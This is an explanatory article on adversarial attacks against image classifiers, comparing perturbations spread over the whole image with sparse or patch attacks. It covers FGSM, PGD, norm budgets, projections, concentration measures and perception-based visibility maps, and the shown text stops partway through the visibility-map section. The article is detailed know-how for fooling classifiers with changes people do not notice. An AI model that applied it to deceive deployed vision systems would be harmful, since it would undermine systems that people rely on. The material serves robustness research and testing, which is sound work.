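# Adversarial image perturbations: varying the strength across every pixel versus changing only a few

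## What does it mean to spread an adversarial change over an image or to concentrate it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, give a wrong answer. The attacker can spread the change very faintly over the whole image, with a strength that may vary from place to place, or concentrate a much stronger change in a handful of pixels or one region. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies such attacks as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input to a model that is already trained and in use.

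### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the common convention that a greyscale image h pixels high and w pixels wide has hw values, a colour image has 3hw, and every value lies between 0 and 1. Image files often store 8 bits per value, so the values change in steps of 1/255. A coordinate is one colour channel of one pixel, so an RGB (red, green, blue) pixel has three coordinates. Photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 classes, usually reach the classifier at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 coordinates. The smaller images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, have 1,024 pixels and 3,072 coordinates.

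The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A loss function then reduces the result to a single number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. In an attack, as lecture notes from MIT describe it, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and searches for a perturbation δ to the input x that makes the loss on x + δ as high as possible.

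The attacker guides this search with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one entry for each coordinate. The sign of an entry indicates whether to raise or lower that coordinate, and its size indicates how strongly the loss responds. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 entries.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest use of the gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

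δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct class, L is the loss and ε is the permitted change. Every coordinate moves up or down by exactly ε. The sign of each gradient entry determines the direction, and its size has no effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why small changes to every pixel work with a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n coordinates moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum changes by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n, while the change to each coordinate stays at ε. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so changing each by 1/255, one 8-bit step, shifts the sum by about 590 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect, because its changes cancel on average. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues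 changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with an ε worth one 8-bit step. Handwritten digits needed a much larger change. At ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

A gradient describes the loss only close to the image where the attacker computed it, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

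xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

where α is the length of a step and Π, the projection, returns the result to the nearest image that the rules allow. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss climbs.) If the rule is that no coordinate may differ from the original by more than ε, the projection simply clips each coordinate back to that limit. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry and colleagues also began the search from random points inside the permitted set. For each of five example images they ran it 100,000 times, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that an attack with nothing but gradients to go on would rarely do much better.

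In this scheme, an attacker is free to choose the set of allowed perturbations, and this choice determines whether the change is spread out or concentrated. For example, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes a version of PGD whose projection keeps changes in at most k pixels and resets all the others.

### Access, targets and success

FGSM and PGD in this form are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can often submit images and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Full access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for studying it: to test a system against the worst case.

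Without gradients, black-box attackers can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, or search by trial and error. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search, which proposes a random change, keeps it if the loss improves and otherwise tries another. The attacker in that paper sees the model's scores for all classes. In a harder setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label.

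An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is usually harder. The difference in code is small. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025), the untargeted attack takes steps that increase the loss for the correct class, and the targeted attack takes steps that decrease the loss for the chosen class.

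The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. A classifier that is right 80% of the time already misclassifies a fifth of the images without any perturbation. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, therefore attack only images that the model classifies correctly, and the success rate is defined the same way here. Some papers instead report robust error, the error rate over all images after the attack, which is not directly comparable. For example, if accuracy is 80% and the success rate is 50%, the robust error is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%.

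A success rate also means little without a limit on the change, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture can always succeed. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports success at stated numbers of altered coordinates. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the tradeoff behind all such limits, in which stronger perturbations usually succeed more often but are easier to see.

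### Four ways to measure size

Attackers state their limits with norms, formulas that reduce a whole perturbation to one number. Four are in common use. To see how they differ, consider two perturbations of a 4 × 4 colour image, which has 48 coordinates, three per pixel. The first changes every coordinate by one step of 1/255. The second changes only one pixel, moving each of its three coordinates by 16 steps. Both perturbations total 48 steps.

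| Norm | How to compute it | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of coordinates that change | 48 | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 48/255 ≈ 0.188 | 48/255 ≈ 0.188 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | √48/255 ≈ 0.027 | √768/255 ≈ 0.109 |
| L-infinity | Largest change to any coordinate | 1/255 ≈ 0.004 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 |

The two perturbations have the same L1 norm. The concentrated one is four times as large in L2, sixteen times as large in L-infinity, and one-sixteenth as large in L0. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count.) The contrast is greater on a full-size photograph. Changing every coordinate of a 224 × 224 image by one step gives an L1 total of about 590, which is also enough to turn 197 black pixels white, or 0.4% of the picture.

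L1 limits the total change but not how it is divided among coordinates, so Shirian and colleagues give their attacker both a budget B for the L1 total and a cap c on the change to any single coordinate. With the budget of 20 that they use on ImageNet and no cap beyond the range of the values themselves, the attacker can use the whole budget on 20 coordinates. With a cap of 1/255, using the whole budget requires changing at least 5,100. They measure how spread out the result is by its effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. In the table's example, this is 48 for the spread perturbation and 3 for the concentrated one, the same as L0. The two measures differ when the changes are uneven. If one coordinate changes by 24 steps and 24 others change by one step each, L0 is 25 but the effective support is 3.84, because one coordinate accounts for half of the total. Across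 18 combinations of attack, standard model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or lower kept a median of 97% of the uncapped attacks' success, while the median effective support nearly tripled. Uncapped L1 attacks therefore often concentrate the change more than necessary.

The L0 norm is ambiguous because some authors count pixels and others count coordinates. The L0 values in the table would be 16 and 1 if they counted pixels. Carlini and Wagner, like Croce and Hein, count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, while Cinà and colleagues count coordinates. Lin and colleagues report 150,523 perturbed "pixels" in one picture, 99.99% of the total, but these must be coordinates if the image has the usual 224 × 224 format. The choice affects results, since a limit of 50 pixels allows changes to as many as 150 coordinates. In the 2020 experiments of Croce and colleagues, random search raised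 the robust error of the ImageNet network VGG-16 to 98.2% with 50 pixels and to 92.8% with 50 coordinates. For ResNet-50, the figures were 95.8% and 88.8%.

### Four designs on one scale

Most image attacks follow one of four designs, and a single inequality covers them all. Let each coordinate i have a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and require

|δᵢ| ≤ ε · wᵢ

If all the weights are 1, the attack is a uniform whole-image attack, as in FGSM and the original form of PGD. If the weights vary across the image, it is a weighted whole-image attack, and the weights come from a map. The two main kinds are visibility maps, which estimate how easily a person would notice a change at each pixel, and importance maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's output.

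A weighted attack becomes a sparse attack when most of its weights are zero, so that it changes only a small number of pixels, which can be anywhere in the image. If the nonzero weights form one or a few connected areas, it is a region attack, such as a patch or a frame around the picture. A perturbation's support is the set of pixels or coordinates it changes. A 20 × 20 patch, one of the sizes that Croce and colleagues tested, has a support of 400 pixels, or 0.8% of a 224 × 224 image.

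The designs therefore form a range with no sharp borders. Fan, Wu and colleagues use this in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*. They write the change at each position as a magnitude times a selector that is either 0 or 1, and they require exactly k selectors to be 1. When every selector is 1, this is an ordinary whole-image attack, and their algorithm starts from there. A term that makes selectors switch on in groups moves the method towards region attacks. Another term, with a weight for each pixel, makes changes smaller where people are more sensitive to them.

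In practice, the designs differ in how the map is chosen. A weighted attack normally uses a map prepared before the attack begins, while a sparse attacker has to find the support (the set of pixels to change) during the attack. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to pick 50 pixels out of 50,176.

A map can also guide an attack without limiting it. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, keep the limits unchanged and add a reward for placing more of the change at important locations. The attack can still alter every coordinate, so the perturbation doesn't have to be sparse. Even so, the most important tenth of locations received between 19.2% and 30.4% of the total change, versus about 11% in comparable attacks without the reward.

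None of the four norms accounts for position. If the altered pixel in the 4 × 4 example moved from a patch of grass to a clear sky, every entry in the table would stay the same, though a person would find the pixel far sooner. So the norms cannot be used to tell whether a spread-out or a concentrated change is harder to see when both fool the model. The answer is not intuitively clear either, because both kinds of change can be noticeable. Croce and Hein point out that an attack limited only in the number of pixels it changes usually gives those pixels colours quite unlike their surroundings, so they are easy to spot. An attack with a small L-infinity limit avoids this but has to touch every pixel, including those in areas of even colour, where almost any variation shows. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in 2016 that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

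### Why researchers use sparse attacks that people can see

Many sparse and region attacks are not designed to be hidden, and some simulate accidents. Croce and Hein thought that limiting the number of changed pixels tests how a model copes with failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen. They thought a tiny, exact adjustment to every pixel was unlikely to occur in practice.

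Other attacks need to work outside the computer. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. They printed the patch and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG16 had classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence, but with the patch present it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues argued that such an attacker may not care about being noticed, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and anyone who does notice the patch may take it for art.

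Sparse attacks also help researchers study models. Researchers can learn little about what a classifier relied on from a perturbation of nearly every coordinate. Lin and colleagues show two attacks on the same photograph, both built on the network VGG-16, that each led a second network, VGG-19, to label it a mink with about 98% confidence. A repeated form of FGSM changed 150,523 coordinates, while their sparse attack changed four, few enough to examine one by one.

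A model that resists one kind of change may fail under another. Cinà and colleagues argue that L0 attacks can expose weaknesses that tests with L2 and L-infinity limits miss. Croce and colleagues add that sparse changes are sometimes the only kind possible outside computer vision, as in malware detection, where an attacker can alter only a limited number of a program's features.

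## How does an attacker divide a limited budget among pixels?

An attacker should favour pixels where a small change raises the loss a lot and people are unlikely to notice it. How strongly to favour them depends on how changes count towards the budget. If doubling a change uses four times as much of the budget, the attacker should spread the perturbation over many pixels. If doubling it uses only twice as much, the attacker should put the whole budget into one pixel, or into a few if no single pixel can change enough.

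### The best division under each norm

For a small perturbation, the loss is almost a linear function of the changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the original image. Each coordinate independently adds its gradient entry times its change to the attacker's gain, so the total gain is the inner product of g and δ. To maximize it, the attacker gives each change the same sign as its gradient entry and then has only the sizes to choose.

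Under an L-infinity limit, changing one coordinate doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The attacker should therefore change every coordinate by the full amount ε, as in FGSM.

Under an L2 limit, all coordinates share one budget, and each change uses an amount proportional to its square. Enlarging a big change therefore uses more budget than enlarging a small one by the same amount. At the best division, the last bit of budget used on each coordinate brings the same gain. Otherwise, the attacker could move some budget to a coordinate where it brings more. The gains are equal when the changes are proportional to the gradient entries.

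Under an L1 limit, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at every coordinate, so the attacker should put the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. If several coordinates tie for the largest, any division among them is equally good, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

An L0 limit lets the attacker change k coordinates by any amount that keeps them within the valid range of image values. If that range is 0 to 1, a coordinate with value 0.9 can rise by 0.1 or fall by 0.9. The attacker should multiply each gradient entry by the room for change in the useful direction and pick the k largest products. A coordinate with gradient 1 and room 0.9 is therefore a better choice than one with gradient 4 and room 0.1.

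Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a single formula for all the Lp norms, in which p = 1, 2 and infinity are special cases. The size of each change is proportional to

|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

The exponent on the gradient magnitude is 0 for L-infinity, so all changes are the same size, and 1 for L2, so each change is proportional to the gradient magnitude. The exponent grows without limit as p approaches 1, so in the limit the whole budget goes to the largest gradient entry.

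The resulting gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) divides the required change in loss by the dual norm to get the size of the smallest perturbation that can achieve it. For example, with g = (4, 3, 2, 1) and a required gain of 18, the smallest size is 18/10 = 1.8 in L-infinity, 18/√30 ≈ 3.29 in L2, and 18/4 = 4.5 in L1.

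### Adding visibility weights

These norms treat all pixels alike. Suppose a visibility map gives each pixel a weight wᵢ, which is high where people notice changes easily. One natural measure of total visibility is the weighted sum of squares, w₁δ₁² + … + wₙδₙ². A high weight makes a change count more toward this sum, whereas in the previous section's inequality, |δᵢ| ≤ ε · wᵢ, it allowed a larger change.

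To reach a required gain at the lowest such cost, the attacker again equalises what the last bit of spending brings at each pixel. Enlarging δᵢ slightly adds gain in proportion to gᵢ and cost in proportion to wᵢδᵢ. The ratio is the same everywhere if

δᵢ = μ · gᵢ/wᵢ

where μ is a constant that sets the overall size. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes at least a little, because the first small part of a squared cost is almost free.

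Suppose an image has four greyscale pixels with gradient g = (4, 3, 2, 1) and weights w = (4, 1, 1, 1), so that the pixel with the most influence is also the most visible. The attacker needs a gain of 18. Dividing g by w pixel by pixel gives the perturbation (1, 3, 2, 1), which has a gain of 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 18. The table compares it with other perturbations that reach the same gain, using three measures of size.

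| Division of the changes | Changes | Sum of w·δ² | Sum of w·\|δ\| | Largest w·\|δ\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to g/w | 1, 3, 2, 1 | **18** | 10 | 4 |
| Proportional to 1/w | 0.64, 2.57, 2.57, 2.57 | 21.5 | 10.3 | **2.57** |
| Equal | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Proportional to g | 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 | 28.1 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Best single pixel | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 36 | **6** | 6 |

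When changes are squared before they count against the budget, the weighted division uses the least budget and changing a single pixel uses twice as much. Following the gradient while ignoring visibility is worse than changing all pixels equally, because it makes the largest change at the most visible pixel.

The order changes if the budget used at each pixel is proportional to the size of the change, as in the fourth column. Each unit of gain then always uses wᵢ/|gᵢ| of the budget, which is 1 at the first pixel, 1/3 at the second, 1/2 at the third and 1 at the fourth. The attacker should get all 18 units of gain from the second pixel, which uses 6 units of budget. The weighted division uses 10 and equal changes use 12.6. Changing only the first pixel would use 18, even though its gradient entry is larger than the second pixel's.

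The last column applies if a person attends only to the most visible change. The best division then makes the change at every pixel equally visible, so the changes are proportional to 1/w. This is a weighted whole-image attack that takes its limits from the visibility map and uses only the gradient's sign.

So the better design depends on how errors at different pixels add up in perception, and this matters much more in a full-size image than in this example. Suppose all 50,176 pixels of a greyscale photograph have the same gradient entry and the same weight. If each pixel adds to the perceived error in proportion to the square of its change, putting the whole change in one pixel (if that pixel could change enough) produces 50,176 times as much error as spreading it evenly. If each pixel adds error in proportion to the change itself, both designs produce the same total.

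Other exponents are possible. If a change δᵢ uses wᵢ|δᵢ|ᵐ of the budget, with m above 1, the best changes are proportional to (|gᵢ|/wᵢ)^(1/(m − 1)). A higher exponent therefore makes the changes more even. An exponent of 3, which fits some of the human data described in "What do people notice?", would give changes of about (1.4, 2.4, 2.0, 1.4) in the example.

### Caps and image bounds

Capping the change to each pixel limits how much an attacker facing a proportional cost can concentrate on a single pixel. In the example, suppose that no pixel may change by more than 3. The attacker starts with the second pixel, which has the highest |g|/w, and changes it by 3 for a gain of 9. The third pixel then adds 6. The first and fourth pixels tie, so either can supply the remaining 3. The total cost rises from 6 to 9, and the number of altered pixels rises from one to three.

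Every L1 attack on images is subject to a limit like this, because the values must stay between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proved that the best linear step under an L1 budget fills coordinates in order of gradient size, moving each as far as the image allows until the budget runs out. The step is therefore less sparse than the one-coordinate answer suggests. They calculated that, for images with random values and budgets in the range normally used, a step with budget B changes more than 2B coordinates on average. With the budget of 12 common on CIFAR-10, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 coordinates.

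The APGD-L1 attack starts by changing a fifth of the coordinates at each step, because changing far fewer would make progress too slow for an attack limited to about 100 steps. It then gradually reduces the number. By the last iterations, it changed about 2B coordinates per step on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the algorithm did not require this.

### Returning to the permitted set

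After each step, the perturbation may exceed the L1 budget, a cap or the range of valid values. The attacker then has to find the nearest perturbation that respects all three limits at once. Shirian and colleagues give the solution as

zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), ℓᵢ, uᵢ)

where v is the perturbation after the step and z is the corrected one. The inner part is called soft thresholding: it shrinks every change by the same amount λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. The outer part clips the result to the lower limit ℓᵢ and upper limit uᵢ, which combine the cap with the room left in the image. For a pixel value of 0.98 and a cap of 0.05, for instance, the permitted change runs from −0.05 to +0.02.

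If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, the attacker needs the λ that makes the total equal to the budget. The total never rises as λ grows, so the attacker can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

For example, take v = (6, 3, 2, 1), a budget of 6 and a cap of 3. With λ = 1, shrinking gives (5, 2, 1, 0) and clipping then gives (3, 2, 1, 0), which uses the budget exactly. Handling the limits separately gives a different answer. Projecting onto the L1 budget first and then clipping gives about (3, 1.33, 0.33, 0), which leaves more than a fifth of the budget unused. Clipping first and then projecting gives (2.25, 2.25, 1.25, 0.25), which uses the whole budget but is farther from v than the exact solution.

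Earlier L1 attacks applied the L1 projection and then clipped to the image range. Croce and Hein proved that this never yields a larger L1 total than the exact projection and often yields a smaller one. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 models, the exact projection improved nearly every attack. Clipping before projecting appears to do less harm. Shirian and Vadaei apply the caps and image bounds before the L1 projection, and switching to the exact projection changed their success rates by at most 0.4 percentage points.

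Applying the limits only after the attack has finished weakens it far more than applying them during the search, because the attacker can't move the lost change to other pixels. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested an L1 attack that ignored the range of valid values. It fooled the ImageNet network VGG-16 almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but succeeded only 13% of the time after they clipped the results to valid values. Shirian and colleagues ran the same test on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255. APGD-L1 succeeded on 92% of images when the cap applied throughout the search, and on 47% when they clipped the finished perturbations. For FMN-L1, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the rates were 92% and 4%. The larger drop makes sense, since a perturbation that only just succeeds is likely to fail if any of it is removed.

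### Norms between L1 and L2

L1 and L2 are the ends of a continuous range. With p = 1.5, the exponent in Lyu and colleagues' formula is 2, so a coordinate with twice the gradient receives four times the change. The table shows how five norms divide a perturbation among four unweighted coordinates with g = (4, 3, 2, 1). The last three columns give measures of concentration, which the next part explains.

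| Norm | Share of the total change | Effective support | Gini index | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| L1.5 | 53%, 30%, 13%, 3% | 2.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| L1.1 | 95%, 5%, 0.1%, 0.0001% | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| L1 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used L1.5 to edit photographs so that a classifier assigned them to a chosen class, to show which features the classifier relies on. L1 edits gave single pixels extreme, unnatural colours, and L2 edits spread into the background. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged which edits of 94 images were "subtle, yet understandable". They chose 49% of the L1.5 edits, 42% of the L2 edits and 35% of the L1 edits. However, these edits were meant to be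 seen and came from a model trained to resist attacks, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would miss an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

No efficient projection exists for norms such as L1.5, so Boreiko and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe method, which doesn't need one. At each step, it finds the permitted image that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two permitted images is also permitted, so the search never reaches a forbidden image. The same power formula gives the best image, except that any coordinate that would leave the valid range stops at its limit. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang used this method in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) to compare values of p from just above 1 to 2. They judged 1.3 to 1.5 the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations.

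### Measuring concentration

All four coordinates change in each of the first four rows of the table, so counting altered coordinates (L0) would not distinguish them. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, criticise L0 because it counts a tiny value the same as a large one, so a little noise makes the count meaningless. Duhme and colleagues add that very small changes are invisible anyway.

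Effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, avoids this problem because very small changes hardly affect it. For the L2 row above, it is 10²/30, or about 3.33.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the total is divided. Sort the N changes from smallest to largest and call their sizes c₁ to c_N. The index is then

1 − 2 · Σₖ (cₖ/‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N

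It is 0 when all changes are equal and 1 − 1/N when all the change is in one of the N coordinates. The maximum is therefore 0.75 for four coordinates and almost 1 for a photograph.

The Hoyer measure rescales the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm so that it always runs from 0 to 1:

(√N − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂)/(√N − 1)

The ratio in the numerator is the square root of the effective support. For images of the same size, a higher Hoyer value therefore always means a lower effective support, so both measures rank perturbations in the same order by how concentrated they are. The Gini index can rank them differently because it gives more weight to small changes.

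Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. One requires measured sparsity to fall when some of the change moves from a large coordinate to a smaller one. Another requires sparsity to stay the same when two copies of the same data are placed side by side. The Hoyer measure fails this second requirement because it is 1 for one altered coordinate out of four but 0.77 for two equal changes out of eight. This matters when comparing perturbations of images of different sizes, such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not when comparing two perturbations of the same photograph.

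Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) apply these formulas to the gradient in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, dividing its effective support by the number of coordinates. The square root of the result is the cosine of the angle between the best L2 step and the best L-infinity step. It is also the share of the maximum gain that equal-sized changes to every coordinate achieve at the same L2 norm. For g = (4, 3, 2, 1), this share is 91%, so the attacker loses little by ignoring the sizes of the gradient entries. If only one of the four entries were nonzero, the share would be 50%.

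### Where the linear approximation fails

All these divisions assume that the gradient stays the same as the image changes, which is accurate for very small budgets. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the best L2 and L-infinity steps reach a loss within order ε² of the maximum available. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) has a similar result for any norm, with an error that shrinks faster than ε. But neither result guarantees that a particular budget is small enough for the assumption to be accurate.

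The main correction is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries show how each coordinate's influence changes as that coordinate moves. The other entries show how changing one coordinate alters another's influence, which the linear formula omits.

Concentrated changes are more prone to these errors because they usually take the image farther from the original in L2. Suppose all 150,528 coordinates of a colour photograph have gradient entries of the same size. An attacker could change every coordinate by 1/255, or get the same linear gain by changing about 590 of them by the full range from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is 1.5 for the spread change and 24 for the concentrated one, about 16 times as far. If the curvature were similar in both directions, the correction to the linear estimate would be about 255 times as large for the concentrated change. In practice,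 the sparse attacker would choose coordinates with unusually large gradient entries, which shortens the distance.

Mehouachi and Jabari give a condition under which a single step comes close to the best perturbation under an L2 limit. They assume that the loss curves upwards near the image, so the best perturbation uses the whole budget and points along the gradient at the perturbed image. The attacker doesn't know that gradient in advance, but can approach it by taking a step, recomputing the gradient there, and repeating, starting from the original image each time. The process converges if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖₂ is below 1, where ε is the budget, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This means that the gradient changes little over the length of the step compared with its own size. FGSM is the first round of the L-infinity version.

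The approximation can fail even at a common budget. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them, and generating those images with FGSM saves time. When Mehouachi and Jabari did this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the model's accuracy against 50-step PGD suddenly collapsed. After such a collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, a model still resists single-step attacks, so anyone who tested it only with FGSM would wrongly think it robust. Mehouachi and Jabari suspect that the collapse occurs when an L-infinity attack changes every coordinate by the same amount even though the gradient is concentrated in a few of them.

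SparseFool, which Modas and colleagues proposed, deals with curvature as PGD does, by recomputing the gradient as it goes. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and changes the most influential coordinate until the image reaches that surface or the coordinate reaches its limit. If the coordinate reaches its limit first, SparseFool continues with the next one. The real boundary is flat only near the image, so a large change to a few coordinates can fail to cross it. In that case, SparseFool computes a new flat surface from the current position and tries again.

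Curvature makes the L0 problem especially hard. If the loss were linear, the attacker could choose the k coordinates with the largest possible gains. In a real network, the value of changing one pixel depends on which others change, so the attacker would have to compare whole sets of pixels. Modas and colleagues note that finding the smallest successful set is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so their attack minimises the L1 norm instead.

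## How are whole-image changes matched to what the eye misses?

The four-pixel example in the previous section started with known visibility weights. For a real photograph, the attacker has to compute a weight for every pixel, usually from the picture alone. Vision research offers some rules for this. People's ability to see a small change depends on the brightness, texture and colour around it, and on how fine the pattern of changes is.

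### What makes a small change hard to see

A just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer can detect under stated viewing conditions. It tends to grow with the strength of the signal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, give the classical approximation, a generalised form of Weber's law:

JND(X) = kX + c

Here X is the strength of the signal, k is a fraction that depends on the kind of stimulus, and c keeps the threshold above zero when the signal is very weak. If k were 0.02 and c were 1, a signal of 50 could change by 2 before anyone noticed, and a signal of 200 by 5.

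How much a pixel can change before people notice depends on its surroundings. The eye adjusts to the brightness of the background (luminance adaptation), which alters how large a difference must be to show. Strong variation nearby also hides changes (contrast masking), so speckles are harder to see on gravel than on a plain wall. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis on hiding identifying marks in images, combines both effects in a just-noticeable-difference (JND) map, which estimates the largest change people would miss at each pixel. The estimate rises with local contrast.

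The thesis also adjusts the map by colour channel, since people are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. The usual formula for converting colour to greyscale, 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, also gives red and green more weight than blue. Raising green by 10 steps brightens a pixel by about 5.9, while raising blue by 10 brightens it by about 1.1.

People also see very fine patterns less easily than coarser ones. Researchers measure fineness by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles within a given angle of view, which depends on the viewer's distance from the screen. Halving that distance, or doubling the picture's width and height, halves the frequency. Fine noise that is invisible at arm's length can therefore become visible when someone zooms in.

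### A visibility map from local contrast

In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) built one of the simplest visibility maps, using only contrast masking. For each pixel, they compute the standard deviation (SD) of the values in the 3 × 3 block around it. The pixel's sensitivity, meaning how visible a one-unit change is there, is 1/SD.

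Suppose a block contains the values 90, 150, 110, 160, 100, 140, 120, 170 and 130, in steps of 1/255. Their mean is 130, and the squared differences from it add up to 6,000. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives an SD of 25.8. The table compares this block with a nearly flat one and with one across a sharp edge.

| Block | Rows of values | SD | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 200, 201, 200 / 201, 200, 201 / 200, 201, 200 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
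| Textured | 90, 150, 110 / 160, 100, 140 / 120, 170, 130 | 25.8 | 0.039 |
| Edge | 50, 200, 200 / 50, 200, 200 / 50, 200, 200 | 70.7 | 0.014 |

According to this map, changing the centre of the flat block by one step is as visible as changing the centre of the textured block by 52 steps. The map is right that changes are easier to see in flat areas. Luo and colleagues changed ten pixels in a photograph by the same amount, first on a cluttered desk and then on a black bag, and the changes are hard to find on the desk but easy to see on the bag.

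The size of the ratio is more doubtful because it depends heavily on the choice of a constant. If all nine values were equal, the SD would be 0 and the sensitivity infinite, so a program has to add a small constant to the denominator, much as Weber's law needs c for weak signals. Adding 5 to each SD reduces the ratio from 52 to 5.6.

Local variance also handles edges poorly. The edge block has the lowest sensitivity in the table, although its centre could be a pixel of clear sky beside a roof. Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, criticise local variance because it does not separate edges from textures, and because outliers, blur and background clutter easily distort it.

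### Making visible changes more expensive

Luo and colleagues multiply each change by the pixel's sensitivity and add up the results:

D = |δ₁|/SD₁ + |δ₂|/SD₂ + … + |δₙ|/SDₙ

The attacker may use any perturbation that keeps D below a chosen limit. Each pixel adds to D in proportion to its change, so the best pixels to change are those with the most gain per unit of D, as in the previous section. Luo and colleagues rank pixels by this ratio, which here is the gradient entry times the SD. They use a targeted attack to increase the gap between the probability of the chosen class and the highest probability of any other class.

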